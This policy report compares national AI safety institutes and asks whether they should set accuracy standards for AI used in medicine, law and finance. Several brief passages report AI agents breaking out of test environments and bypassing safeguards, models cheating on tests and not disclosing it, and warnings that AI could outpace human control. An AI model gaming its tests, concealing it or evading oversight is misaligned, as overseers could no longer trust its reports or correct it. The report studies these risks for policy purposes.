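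The sessions grew out of the AI Action Plan, which called for NIST to launch efforts in particular fields, such as healthcare, energy and agriculture. These were meant to speed up the development and adoption of national AI standards and to measure how much AI raises productivity in realistic work. This is the closest thing in current American policy to an instruction to set sector standards, though it applies to NIST as a whole and calls for measuring productivity.

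A tool can raise productivity and still make serious errors. Suppose a tool that writes up consultations saves each doctor an hour a day but records the wrong dose in one note out of 500. The tool would look excellent if it were measured only by hours saved. The wrong doses would count only if someone checked the notes against what the doctor and patient had said, then decided how many saved hours would outweigh a wrong dose.

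An adoption programme could still lead to work on accuracy. A hospital may be holding back because it cannot tell how often a product errs, and a good measure of error would remove that barrier. Stevie Bergman, CAISI's head of applied systems, seemed to have something like this in mind at a conference in Washington after the workshops. Bergman wanted to help adopters work out "which should I adopt, which is best for my use cases", according to GovCIO Media's *As Agentic AI Emerges, NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up* (2026). In February, Mayron had suggested a benchmark for how AI agents handle personal information in regulated sectors, though this would measure privacy rather than accuracy.

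Both ideas amount to publishing test methods and letting the buyer set the pass level, which works well when the buyer is the one who suffers from errors. A bank that buys a poor tool for its own analysts will notice. If it buys a chatbot that gives customers slightly wrong advice about pensions, the customers bear much of the loss, perhaps decades later, and the bank may reasonably conclude that the product suits its purposes. CAISI addressed its invitation to organisations that might adopt AI. Patients and customers had no obvious way to take part unless an organisation chose to present their problems as its own.

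In March, NIST said it aimed to produce a "roadmap" of CAISI evaluation projects that would lower barriers, and to publish an account of barriers for other agencies to address. In April, CAISI was reviewing the submissions. By the time Bergman spoke, the work had become a project to ease the adoption of AI agents in the three sectors. It included what GovCIO Media called a community engagement tool to support interoperability (the ability of different systems to work together). Bergman expected pilots and evaluations to help experts judge whether a system was fit for their purpose, and said papers and guidelines could follow. None of these plans included a required level of accuracy.

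### How NIST divides the work

CAISI and the Information Technology Laboratory (ITL) are the two parts of NIST that work on AI for people outside the agency. ITL is responsible for much of the work a reliability standard needs. In the March briefing, CAISI's focus areas were the adoption of AI across the American economy, adoption of American AI abroad, competition with China, secure deployment, and protection from adversaries. ITL's first focus area was transforming how people measure the trustworthiness of AI systems, and another was helping others make informed decisions about using AI.

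ITL runs a programme called ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), which gives organisations resources to evaluate their own systems and judge the effects of deploying them. NIST has also published outlines of two early drafts, one on testing AI and one on documenting data and models, which it plans to develop and submit to formal standards bodies. The work of ITL and CAISI is not clearly divided. The June 2025 description of CAISI's tasks, reproduced by SSTI, named ITL as its partner in helping industry with voluntary standards, but the current version mentions only "NIST staff".

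NIST has come closest to a sector reliability standard in forensics, where its Guardians of Forensic Evidence programme deals with tools that detect deepfakes (convincing fake images, video or sound). Examiners have little reason to trust these tools, because there are few benchmarks for them and little openness about their performance. NIST set up a working group of forensic specialists and planned to release a first kit of tools, data and benchmarks in September 2026. It aims to produce a benchmark that validates the tools' reliability well enough for a courtroom. The tools have a narrow use and a known group of professional users, and NIST can make its own fakes, so it knows the right answer in each case. Family law and primary care offer none of these advantages, so success in forensics would be weak evidence that NIST could do the same for a medical chatbot.

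NIST's standards staff also have unfinished work on older kinds of AI. Jesse Dunietz, who leads NIST's standards and policy engagement on AI, told the same Washington conference that organisations are still mostly deploying predictive machine learning, and that the standards community had "barely got our hands around" how to evaluate it. Hospital software that predicts which patients will deteriorate is one example. Anyone who wants sector standards from NIST would therefore have to decide whether those standards should cover only chatbots and agents or also the predictive systems that many hospitals and banks already run.

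### The bills before Congress

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), a draft dated 16 June, would give CAISI a statutory basis by establishing a Center for AI Security and Innovation within NIST. The new name would replace "standards" in CAISI's 2025 name with "security", although a clause at the end of the draft still uses the older name.

Most of the centre's duties would concern "covered frontier systems", which its director would have 180 days to define. The director would offer developers voluntary agreements for classified and unclassified tests of risks to national or economic security, including cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The centre would compare American systems with those of foreign adversaries. It would also work on defences against seven kinds of threat, including model theft, data leaks and prompts that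 get round safeguards.

Two clauses of the draft are broader. One has the centre support NIST's laboratories in developing voluntary standards for "the security and reliability of artificial intelligence systems", without limiting this work to frontier systems. Its examples are robustness, interpretability (understanding how a model arrives at its outputs), and the security of data centres and hardware. The other clause lets the centre evaluate "any relevant artificial intelligence system" and leaves the director to decide what is relevant, so the director could choose whether to test medical chatbots. The director would have to consult the defence, energy and homeland security secretaries, the White House science office, the intelligence agencies, and any other agency the director considers relevant. The draft names no health or financial regulator.

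The draft's confidentiality rule would matter more to a sector regulator than either of those clauses. No federal, state, local or tribal government could use information that a developer gave the centre under the act to regulate the developer's related activities. If a developer shared data showing that its model often missed emergencies, the centre could help fix the problem, but the Food and Drug Administration could not base a rule for that developer on the same data. The provision makes sense for a body that depends on voluntary cooperation, since companies will share less if the information may be used against them. It would also make it hard to leave measuring errors to the institute and acting on the measurements to a regulator, because the regulator would need its own source of data.

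The centre would have no regulatory, rule-making or enforcement power, and the law would expire after five years. The June draft has no bill number or named sponsor, and the centre has not taken the name the draft would give it. The present Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will have to start again.

Three other proposals would create the regulator that this draft rules out. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations of frontier AI and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how the powers would work:

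- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers get approval before they release an advanced model.
- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

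None of the three was law in early December. All three are aimed at frontier AI, so a regulator built on any of them would probably give CAISI's security work legal force but leave its sector work voluntary. The liability rule in the SAFE AI Act might cover some everyday harms, such as an agent paying the wrong person, but courts would deal with these only after they happened and would have no standard for how often such errors are allowed.

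### Britain's wider start and the renaming of 2025

The British institute began with a broader remit than it has now. Its 2023 founding paper made societal impacts one of four areas for early tests. These impacts included bias, psychological harm, loss of privacy, manipulation, and damage to democracy and to trust in institutions. The UK government expected the institute to do some of this testing after models were in use, with usage data and incident reports. It also suggested that the institute might help set up a way for the public to report harm from AI, and expected the areas of interest to grow with the institute.

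None of this was a plan to check medical or legal advice. But the 2023 institute had permission to build much of what a reliability standard for a health chatbot would need, because a chatbot's rare failures show up mainly in usage data and incident reports.

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, narrowed the UK institute's remit in February 2025. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name reflected a focus on serious risks "with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech". Kyle also set up a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, and told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, open or closed.

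In a written statement the same day, *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) said the new name better described priorities that the team had "always focussed on". That is hard to reconcile with the founding paper, which had listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the things to test. But it may fairly describe how the staff had spent their time, since the early published tests dealt with cyberattacks, chemistry, biology, autonomy and safeguards. Either way, the government removed bias from the institute's written remit.

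Security, in Kyle's sense, covers more than catastrophes. Most frauds do far less harm than a biological attack, but Kyle put fraud in the remit because criminals commit it. The British remit therefore depends more on intent than on the size of the harm. The institute may study a case in which a fraudster uses a model to empty a pensioner's account, but if a chatbot's bad tax advice loses the pensioner the same sum, the case belongs to another body. Loss of control is an exception, because Kyle kept it in the remit even though it may involve no criminal. This is a workable way to divide tasks among agencies, but it cannot be justified by claiming that the institute handles the gravest harms and other agencies handle the rest.

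Kyle did say who would handle the work the institute gave up. The Fairness Innovation Challenge, a government programme, would support ways of reducing bias. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's work on AI assurance (checks that an AI system does what its makers claim) was meant to ensure that the economy adopted AI "safely and responsibly". Neither text mentions the accuracy of professional advice, but it would fit most naturally under assurance. In a loose sense, then, Britain had assigned everyday reliability to the department, outside the institute.

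On 22 July 2026 the government redistributed that department's functions to others and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates government from the centre, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). AI strategy and the adoption of AI in the public sector also moved to the Cabinet Office. The announcement did not specify where the work on AI assurance would go, which weakens the argument that the institute can leave everyday reliability to colleagues.

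The move also puts the institute in the department that leads the civil service's adoption of AI. When officials there want to know whether a chatbot can safely answer questions about benefits or tax, they will have the government's best AI testers in their own department. Their requests could lead the institute to take on reliability work without any change to its remit. However, the July announcement does not include such work, and in September the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) described the new vice-chair's role as strategic advice on safety and security.

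### What UK AISI still studies in ordinary use

In March 2026 the junior technology minister told Parliament that the government had established the AI Security Institute to deepen understanding of "frontier AI risks" (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). The institute's own *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of tests, describes its subject slightly more broadly, as domains critical to "national security and public safety". The institute could interpret "public safety" to include a chatbot that tells someone with a severe asthma attack to wait until tomorrow.

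The AI Security Institute has kept some research on how AI affects the people who use it. In June 2026, as part of its Human Influence work, it produced RealityTest, a benchmark for whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when asked. The institute based the questions on how real users ask this, and covered five languages in both text and speech. RealityTest has several features of a good reliability test, including a narrowly defined situation and realistic questions. It also fits a security remit, because a system that passes for human is useful to fraudsters.

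RealityTest suggests that the British remit is looser in practice than Kyle's letter implies. The institute can study ordinary conversations when the behaviour in question, such as deception, also matters for security. Wrong advice about a drug dose has no such connection, and a benchmark for it would also need medical expertise, because a careful layperson can judge whether a system admitted to being an AI but not the right dose for a patient with kidney disease.

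Taking bias out of the remit may matter more if no other body has clearly taken it on, and the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published in September, gives reason to doubt that any has. The committee of MPs and peers found that many regulators are responsible for some harms from AI, but that no single body coordinates them and the laws are "patchy and confused". It concluded that this leaves gaps in which people suffer harm and cannot obtain redress. It also objected that large developers are too free to pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems, since those organisations are often less able to spot the risks.

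The committee was writing about equality, privacy and remedies, so its findings are only indirect evidence about accuracy in medicine or finance, which already have strong regulators. Its point about liability is more directly relevant. A small law firm that buys a research tool is poorly placed to discover that the underlying model generates fake precedents. The developer is better placed to discover this, but may have disclaimed responsibility by contract.

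### The Commons committee and the institute's letter

In October 2026 a second parliamentary committee opened an inquiry into AI adoption, safety and governance, and heard from AI companies, their former employees and the institute. The first report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), followed on 18 November. It calls the institute's work "invaluable" and notes that the institute "is not a regulator". The committee found that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see new models before release, that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when the institute and a company disagree about safety. In September, the Financial Times had reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

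The committee identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. Several concern powers that no one in government, including the institute, now has, such as a legal right to access models and the power to restrict or halt their deployment. Others concern evidence of safety before release, independent checks of companies' claims, compulsory incident reporting, and whistleblower protection. The accuracy of AI in professional work does not appear in any of the ten headings.

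The first gap, however, is familiar from medicine. The committee found that Britain has not defined which harms from AI are acceptable and has no thresholds for risk. It held that a government accountable to Parliament must make these decisions, with researchers informing them. This applies the distinction between measuring error and choosing a pass level to catastrophes. If the distinction holds for a model that might help build a weapon, it should also hold for a dosing tool, and ministers or a medicines regulator would set the pass level.

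The committee also argued that businesses and the public will adopt AI only if they trust it. It described damage to trust from AI agents that had broken out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards. Those incidents are serious, but a patient or a small business is more likely to lose confidence because a chatbot gave a wrong answer about something they knew. Security work alone may therefore not be enough to build trust. The committee addresses everyday harm mainly through proposals for liability, redress and digital rights, most of which help people after something has gone wrong. It also discusses a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, which could apply earlier but would require a way to measure whether a developer had met it.

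Eleven days after the report appeared, the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, warned the prime minister about loss of control in the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Burnham read two passages to a parliamentary committee on 30 November (transcript in Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). The directors wrote that AI companies are using AI to build their next models, and that there is evidence that this is speeding up development. They believed, though they were "highly uncertain", that AI's abilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control it. They also judged that current safety methods have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

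Burnham added that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. Some of the rise may have occurred because people who have just heard about such attacks are more likely to recognise and report them. Even so, the letter and the figure together make it hard to argue that the institute has time to spare from security.

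Prime Minister Burnham then set out four principles: human control at every level, openness about risks and incidents, independent verification, and AI for good. For independent verification, Burnham suggested that outside experts might work inside AI companies to check how well they manage their risks. The institute's staff would be obvious candidates. They would see a model months before any hospital or law firm built a product on it, so they could catch a dangerous ability early but could not yet know how well the finished product would work for patients.

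## India, Singapore, Japan and others: wider or different remits

The written remit of India's institute is much closer to everyday accuracy than those of the American and British institutes. A government committee wants it to draft test methods with sector regulators, and its founders wanted research suited to India's languages and social conditions. But by late 2026, most of its visible work was research projects still under way at universities and companies. Singapore and Japan have done more practical work on finished products. In the European Union, the law requires accuracy in some uses, but bodies other than the AI Office enforce most of that requirement.

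### India's hub and its thirteen projects

The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, argued for an Indian AI safety institute partly because the ability to test AI could help India avoid burdensome rules and make its systems easier to use across borders. Some participants in a consultation on the institute's role warned against adopting Western approaches to AI safety without adapting them to India, according to Mondaq's *India's AI Safety Institute*. Tech Policy Press' *India's AI Safety Institute* (December 2024) urged the institute to concentrate on conditions in India while representing emerging economies internationally.

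Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for electronics and information technology, announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute in January 2025. It has a hub-and-spoke design, according to IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025). The hub is part of the IndiaAI Mission, the government's main AI programme. The spokes are universities, other research bodies and companies, which take on individual projects. In his announcement, Vaishnaw promised research based on Indian datasets and suited to the country's "social, economic, cultural, and linguistic diversity".

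The British institute employs its own testers, whereas India's funds research by people who already work elsewhere. This is cheap and suits a country whose experts on Tamil speech and on forged signatures probably work in different cities. But a university with a grant to build a deepfake detector is not on call to test a new model when a company releases it, and a developer may hesitate to share an unreleased model with a dozen universities. The hub also belongs to the same programme that subsidises India's own foundation models, so a harsh finding about one of those models would reflect badly on the programme.

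India's AI safety institute has a very small budget. The IndiaAI Mission has 10,372 crore rupees for five years (a crore is ten million), according to *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026), a report to India's parliament by the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology. "Safe & Trusted AI", the part of the mission that includes the institute, gets 20.46 crore (a little over $2 million), or about 0.2%. This is a fifth of what the mission set aside for overheads and contingencies. CAISI gets $10 million a year, more than twenty times the yearly average for "Safe & Trusted AI".

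IndiaAI chose eight projects in a first round and five in a second. The government's press office, the Press Information Bureau (2025), listed the second five. Three detect fakes, including one in which the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) in Mandi is working with a state forensic service to recognise doctored recordings and forged signatures. The fourth, Anvil, is a tool for attacking language models to find their weak points. In the fifth, the research group Digital Futures Lab and the data company Karya are measuring gender bias in language models that advise on agriculture, and plan to publish the resulting benchmark.

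The agriculture project comes close to a sector reliability standard because it examines a stated use and who is served badly by the product. A project on bias in medical AI at the National Institute of Technology in Raipur, included in a July 2026 list on the exam preparation site Ease My Prep, comes close for the same reason. Both projects concern how errors are spread between groups. A standard would also need to cover how often errors occur overall, because a medical tool that missed one in five emergencies among both men and women would pass a test for gender bias.

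### Why India treats local accuracy as a safety question

India mostly uses models built by foreign companies. Chetan Mangalwedhe, founder of TalentiFi-X, called the country "overwhelmingly a deployer of others' models" in Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026). A model's ability to help with a biological weapon is much the same in Delhi as in London, so an Indian test of it might add little to a British one. But few foreign testers have reason to check whether a model understands a farmer in rural Maharashtra.

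That farmer and a student in Tamil Nadu who mixes Tamil and English in writing are both examples from *Indic LLM-Arena*, a public leaderboard that AI4Bharat, a research lab at IIT Madras, runs with support from Google Cloud. A benchmark translated from English would contain neither way of speaking. If a health chatbot misinterprets a dialect word for chest pain, the user may be unable to check the answer in English.

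Models' safety behaviour also varies from one Indian language to another, so a model that refuses to help a criminal in one language may help in another. Researchers at the same lab are building tests of whether models recognise frauds common in India and suspicious requests for details of Aadhaar, the national identity system, according to Shaastra's *Marking benchmarks*. Srinivas Padmanabhuni of the testing company AiEnsured told Business Standard that tests should also cover regional accents, gender, caste, religion and differences in wealth.

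Indian law forbids finding out the sex of a foetus in order to abort girls, and AI that reads medical scans could reveal the sex. A benchmark would count a correct answer as a success, even though giving that answer would enable a crime.

These examples justify different kinds of testing in India. Misunderstood dialects are a reliability problem. Weak refusals in Telugu are a security problem that varies by language, so even an institute with a narrow security remit could work on them. It could make refusals equally firm in every Indian language without learning whether a model's medical advice is right.

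Testing for accuracy would also cost far more. Suppose a standard for one kind of health question required evidence that the error rate was probably below 1% in each of the 22 scheduled languages in India's constitution. Testers would need 300 error-free cases per language, or 6,600 in total. If each case took an expert four hours, as in the American legal benchmark, and experts charged 1,000 rupees an hour, the bill would be 2.64 crore rupees, about an eighth of the five-year budget for safe and trusted AI. Translating the cases would save money but lose the informal speech that makes local tests necessary.

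India is also concerned about frontier risks. In July 2026 it was negotiating with the United States for access to Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic lets selected organisations use a powerful model to find software flaws. Indian officials wanted to test critical digital infrastructure, according to IANS's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026).

### What the Guidelines give the institute, and what they leave to regulators

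The fullest account of the remit of India's AI safety institute is in the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), by a committee under Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at IIT Madras. The committee wanted the institute to be the main body guiding the safe and trusted development and use of AI in India. It suggested ten functions, including analysing new risks, training people, forecasting effects on work and privacy, and representing India abroad.

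One of the institute's functions would be to work with agencies and sector regulators to draft guidelines, codes and standards, with "evaluation metrics and testing frameworks". The committee also wanted it to test AI systems for risks and explain how existing laws apply to AI. This remit clearly allows the institute to work out how to measure a medical chatbot's errors, but gives it no power to make anyone use the method.

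The committee's list of risks has no category for plain error. The six categories are malicious use, bias, lack of transparency, systemic risks, loss of control and threats to national security. Wrong advice about a drug dose fits none of them well unless it harms one group more than another. This omission may explain why the funded projects lean towards bias and deepfakes. It does not rule out work on accuracy, since the committee also said that risky uses in health and finance may need extra safeguards.

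The committee left enforcement to the bodies that already govern each field. The finance ministry and the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, would apply the framework to finance. Other regulators would cover securities and insurance, and the Bureau of Indian Standards would develop certification standards. The Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), a government summary, likewise describes the institute's role as "technical validation and safety research" and the regulators' role as "domain-specific enforcement".

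The Reserve Bank of India published a framework for AI in finance in August 2025, and Ravindran's national committee then adapted its seven principles for the whole economy, according to Mondaq's *MeitY unveils India AI Governance Guidelines*. The bank's advisers had also recommended a "tolerant" stance towards a firm's first or one-off AI errors. Like a pass level, though without a number, that is a judgement about acceptable risk, and a customer who loses savings to a bank's first error might disagree with it.

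The plan covers medicine and law less well. For health, the committee's illustrative list of sector bodies includes the medical research council and the National Health Authority, but not the drug regulator that licenses medical devices. It includes no body for legal services, so an institute that built a good test of legal advice would have no obvious regulator to give it to.

Suppliers could still have a financial reason to meet a certification standard that no law required. The committee suggested tax rebates for small businesses that adopt certified AI products, and public recognition for firms that follow voluntary measures.

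### The governance group and the expert committee

Ravindran's committee proposed that the institute work alongside an AI Governance Group, which would coordinate policy across government, and a Technology and Policy Expert Committee, which would advise the group. The institute would give both bodies risk assessments and reports on how far industry complies.

The government set up the first body in April 2026, renaming it the AI Governance and Economic Group and changing its proposed chair and membership. Ravindran's committee had suggested that the government's principal scientific adviser chair it and that regulators, including the Reserve Bank, have seats. Instead, Vaishnaw chairs it, and the members are another minister, senior officials and advisers, according to Vikaspedia's *India establishes AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) for unified national strategy*. No sector regulator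 is a member. The members include the chief economic adviser and a representative of the national security secretariat, as IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* also reports.

One of the group's tasks is to sort uses of AI into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer", based on the available data, skills, legal framework and capacity to cope with effects on jobs. The criteria do not include measured accuracy, so officials relying on them alone could put a triage chatbot in the "deploy" category even if nobody had checked how many emergencies it missed.

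The expert committee followed within days. It draws on academic research, the technology industry and digital policy, and its role is advisory, according to News On AIR's *Govt constitutes technology and policy expert committee to support functioning of AIGEG* (2026). An institute that found a dangerous product would therefore have to persuade other bodies to act.

### What India had by late 2026

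The institute's own record is thin. Around January 2026, the government said all thirteen projects were still under development, Storyboard18 reported. The Press Information Bureau's February summary gives figures for chips, datasets and training places, but mentions no model that the institute has tested. It also lists the institute among the bodies the committee recommended establishing, although the minister had announced it a year earlier.

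Mangalwedhe told Business Standard in September that India's immediate priority was the ability to test AI systems independently, rather than another set of principles. The title of a Hindustan Times opinion piece published the following week, *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026), suggests that India did not yet have a working institute.

The more concrete testing came from outside the institute. In August, AI4Bharat and the company Josh Talks AI launched Voice of India, a platform that evaluates AI on Indian languages, accents and dialects, as well as safety, document processing and Indian legal reasoning (Rediff, *Voice Of India Platform To Assess AI Systems For Indian Contexts*, 2026). The hub-and-spoke institute could adopt this work fairly easily because IIT Madras, where AI4Bharat is based, is already one of its partners.

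The surrounding law may change as well. Aryan's *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (2026) reported that in April the new governance group was preparing to argue for a single legal framework for AI companies, including chatbot makers. On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month. It had not appeared by 6 December, and the ministry attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

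### Singapore and Japan

Singapore's institute, based at Nanyang Technological University, works closely with the media and technology authority, IMDA. Both have published guidance on testing finished applications. Ravindran's committee described Singapore's approach as voluntary and based on particular uses.

In Singapore, the bank regulator produced a method for its own sector, while the institute and IMDA produced general ones. The regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, led the development of Veritas, a method for checking whether financial firms' AI is fair and transparent.

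Japan's institute began with two general guides, published in September 2024. One covers what to evaluate in an AI system, and the other covers red teaming, in which testers attack a system to expose its faults. The institute later set up working groups with industry for particular sectors, including healthcare and robotics. Companies join these groups by choice, and the groups do not license products. Japan's AI law of May 2025 also relies on voluntary compliance, as the *India AI Governance Guidelines* note.

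### Where the law requires more

The EU AI Office has powers that the other institutes lack. Under the AI Act, it can demand information about a general-purpose model, evaluate it and require its developer to reduce serious risks. The European Commission, which the office is part of, can fine developers. These powers concern models, and the Act regulates many professional products separately, as "high-risk" uses.

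For high-risk uses, the EU AI Act requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" and makes suppliers declare their accuracy figures in the instructions, but it sets no numerical minimum. National authorities supervise most of these products, and financial regulators generally supervise those used by banks. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring, emergency triage and tools that help judges interpret the law, but not research tools for private law firms. Even the strictest of these regimes therefore leaves much legal advice without an accuracy rule. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, which had been due to apply from August 2026.

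South Korea's AI Basic Act takes a similar approach with lighter penalties. It places duties on "high-impact" AI, including some uses in healthcare and lending, and the science ministry enforces it with administrative fines. The country's institute, part of a state electronics research centre, conducts research and testing but does not impose the fines.

France's institute, INESIA, links existing bodies, including the cybersecurity agency and the national measurement laboratory. Its founding tasks covered security risks, support for regulation, and the performance and reliability of AI models. The measurement laboratory has experience relevant to reliability, but the institute's remit does not single out medicine, law or finance.

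Canada's institute mainly supports research on the safety of advanced AI. Australia announced its own institute in November 2025 to test AI and advise ministers and regulators. Neither institute's founding plan included accuracy standards for a profession.

### The network's joint tests

The international network has run three joint tests, all of which covered some aspect of everyday reliability. In the first, in November 2024, testers from the United States, Britain and Singapore examined Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They tested its academic knowledge, its performance in several languages and its tendency to add facts that were not in a text it was given, which matters to any doctor who uses AI to summarise notes. The main lesson was that small differences in how teams ran a test could change the result.

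The second exercise, which began before the Paris summit of February 2025, tested the safeguards of two open-weight models in ten languages, including English, French, Kiswahili and Telugu. Telugu is spoken mainly in southern India, although India was not a founding member of the network. The teams translated more than 6,000 prompts on privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to get round safeguards. People and a language model graded the answers.

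The effectiveness of safeguards varied by language and type of harm, and the automated grader did not always agree with the human graders. The teams concluded that translations need cultural adaptation and that graders need clearer instructions. Although the total sample was large, it included only a little over 100 prompts for each type of harm in each language. Even 120 answers without a failure would show only that the failure rate was probably below 2.5%.

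The third exercise, in 2025, dealt with AI agents. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the part on cybersecurity. The teams ran tasks from public benchmarks on both open and closed models. They concentrated on how to run such tests, so the exercise is poor evidence about which agents are safe. One difficulty is that an incompetent agent can appear safe, because it cannot leak the contents of a customer's file that it fails to open.

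None of the three exercises set a pass level or tested a named product for a profession. But they show that institutes with different remits can work together on languages and agents without first agreeing on who should regulate medicine.

### How the remits compare

The institutes differ in their access to models as much as in their written tasks. The EU can demand access by law, while Britain depends on developers' consent. In October 2026 Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the country had secured the latest generation of models for safety testing, according to webindia123's *Build machines that serve us* (2026). In summer 2026 India was still negotiating for access to one company's programme.

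| Institute | Written remit | Sector work in practice | Legal powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (CAISI) | National-security tests, voluntary standards, foreign AI | Listening sessions and a project on adoption in healthcare, finance and education | None over developers |
| United Kingdom (UK AISI) | Serious risks with security implications | Some research on ordinary users; no professional accuracy standards | None over developers |
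| India | Broad safety research, testing and draft standards with regulators | Funded projects, including bias in medical and agricultural AI | None; sector regulators enforce |
| Singapore | Research and testing methods for safe AI | Guidance on finished applications; related pilot with deployers | None; regulators act separately |
| Japan | Evaluation methods, guidance and cooperation | Working groups, including healthcare and robotics | None |
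| South Korea | Research and testing of advanced AI | No professional accuracy standard; law covers high-impact uses | None; ministry enforces the law |
| France (INESIA) | Security risks, support for regulation, performance and reliability | Draws on the national measurement laboratory | None of its own |
| Canada | Research on advanced AI safety | No accuracy standard in its founding plan | None |
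| Australia | Testing and advice to government | Advice to regulators planned | None |
| EU AI Office | Supervision of general-purpose models | Other authorities supervise most high-risk uses | Can demand information and changes; Commission can fine |

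## The argument that sector work makes institutes better at testing

Someone who cares only about catastrophes could still want an AI safety institute to work on medicine or law, if the practice made its staff better at testing for cyberattacks and biological weapons. The argument has four premises:

1. Tests of a model alone have weak external validity, which means that their results are a poor guide to what happens outside the test, with real users and real conditions.
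2. Work in a sector gives an institute real users, reference answers from experts and failures that people have actually observed.
3. The methods that staff learn this way carry over to frontier risk tests.
4. Frontier tests improve more than they would if the staff spent the same effort on them directly.

### The Ada Lovelace Institute's critique

*Safety first?*, published in May 2024 by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, is the best-known case against relying on model tests. It argued that such tests could not establish whether AI was safe for people in real conditions. Britain's AI safety institute, then six months old, was mainly testing models such as GPT-4 rather than products such as ChatGPT.

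One objection was that developers can game the tests by training a model on the questions it will face or by picking the tests that suit it. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024), which drew on interviews with 16 experts, compared training on the questions to seeing an exam paper before the exam. It suggested that governments keep some test material confidential.

An institute may also test one version of a product while the public uses another, and even a small alteration can have unpredictable effects on the product's behaviour or override its safety features. The Ada Lovelace Institute called this a "bait-and-switch" dynamic, though it can happen without any intent to deceive.

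The deepest objection was that safety depends on more than the model. Whether an app built on GPT-4 is safe, for example, depends on its setting and on how people behave when they use it. Someone who tests a cancer drug or an aircraft engine knows fairly well how and where people will use it, and can weigh its risks against how well it works, but testers of a general-purpose model know much less about how and where people will use it.

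The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted the British institute to work with sector regulators to develop ways of testing products in particular settings. It suggested including tools the government was piloting, such as Red Box. It also called for new legal powers to obtain models and training data and to block unsafe releases. At the time, three of the four leading developers had reportedly failed to give the British institute the pre-release access it had requested.

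All this was meant to tell regulators and buyers whether products work. The Ada Lovelace Institute did not argue that testing hospital software would improve tests for biological weapons, so this half of the argument needs other support.

### What has changed since 2024

The institutes have largely accepted that testing should cover products. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute reported a consensus in the international network that evaluators should test AI systems as well as models, although the members had not settled how.

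The legal powers did not follow, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that Parliament had passed no frontier AI law by early 2026. The Ada Lovelace Institute was still dissatisfied in May 2026, when it found limited evidence that current methods of checking public-sector AI are effective, according to Think Digital Partners' *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance* (2026).

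Models themselves now game tests. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that every model it had tested for cheating had attempted it. A model might exploit a flaw in the test environment and so appear to have solved a problem it had avoided. The models did not reliably disclose their cheating when asked.

### How well model tests predict what happens in use

A model can also perform differently in a public product than in testing. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through the public chat window and through the application programming interface (API), the direct connection that developers and most testers use. Across seven systems and nine benchmarks, accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as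 the difference between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4. Changing the API's instructions and settings to reproduce the chat window's behaviour did not reliably close the gap.

The 3.4-point gap is modest, and its cause is unclear, partly because companies do not reveal exactly which model answers in the chat window. The researchers also turned off memory and, where they could, web search, so the full product might do better or worse than the version they tested.

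A model test can also make a product look too dangerous. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues describe a pilot of NIST's ARIA programme that examined seven applications from five organisations. The testers used fixed prompts, then people who tried to break each application's rules, then ordinary users. NIST (2025) gives example risk scores out of 10, based on annotators' judgements. A meal planner scored 6.30 on fixed prompts and 3.56 with ordinary users. An application for discussing television series without spoilers scored lower on fixed prompts (2.29) than with ordinary users (3.58). The meal planner had only eight fixed prompts and the television application three, so these scores illustrate the problem but don't show how large it usually is.

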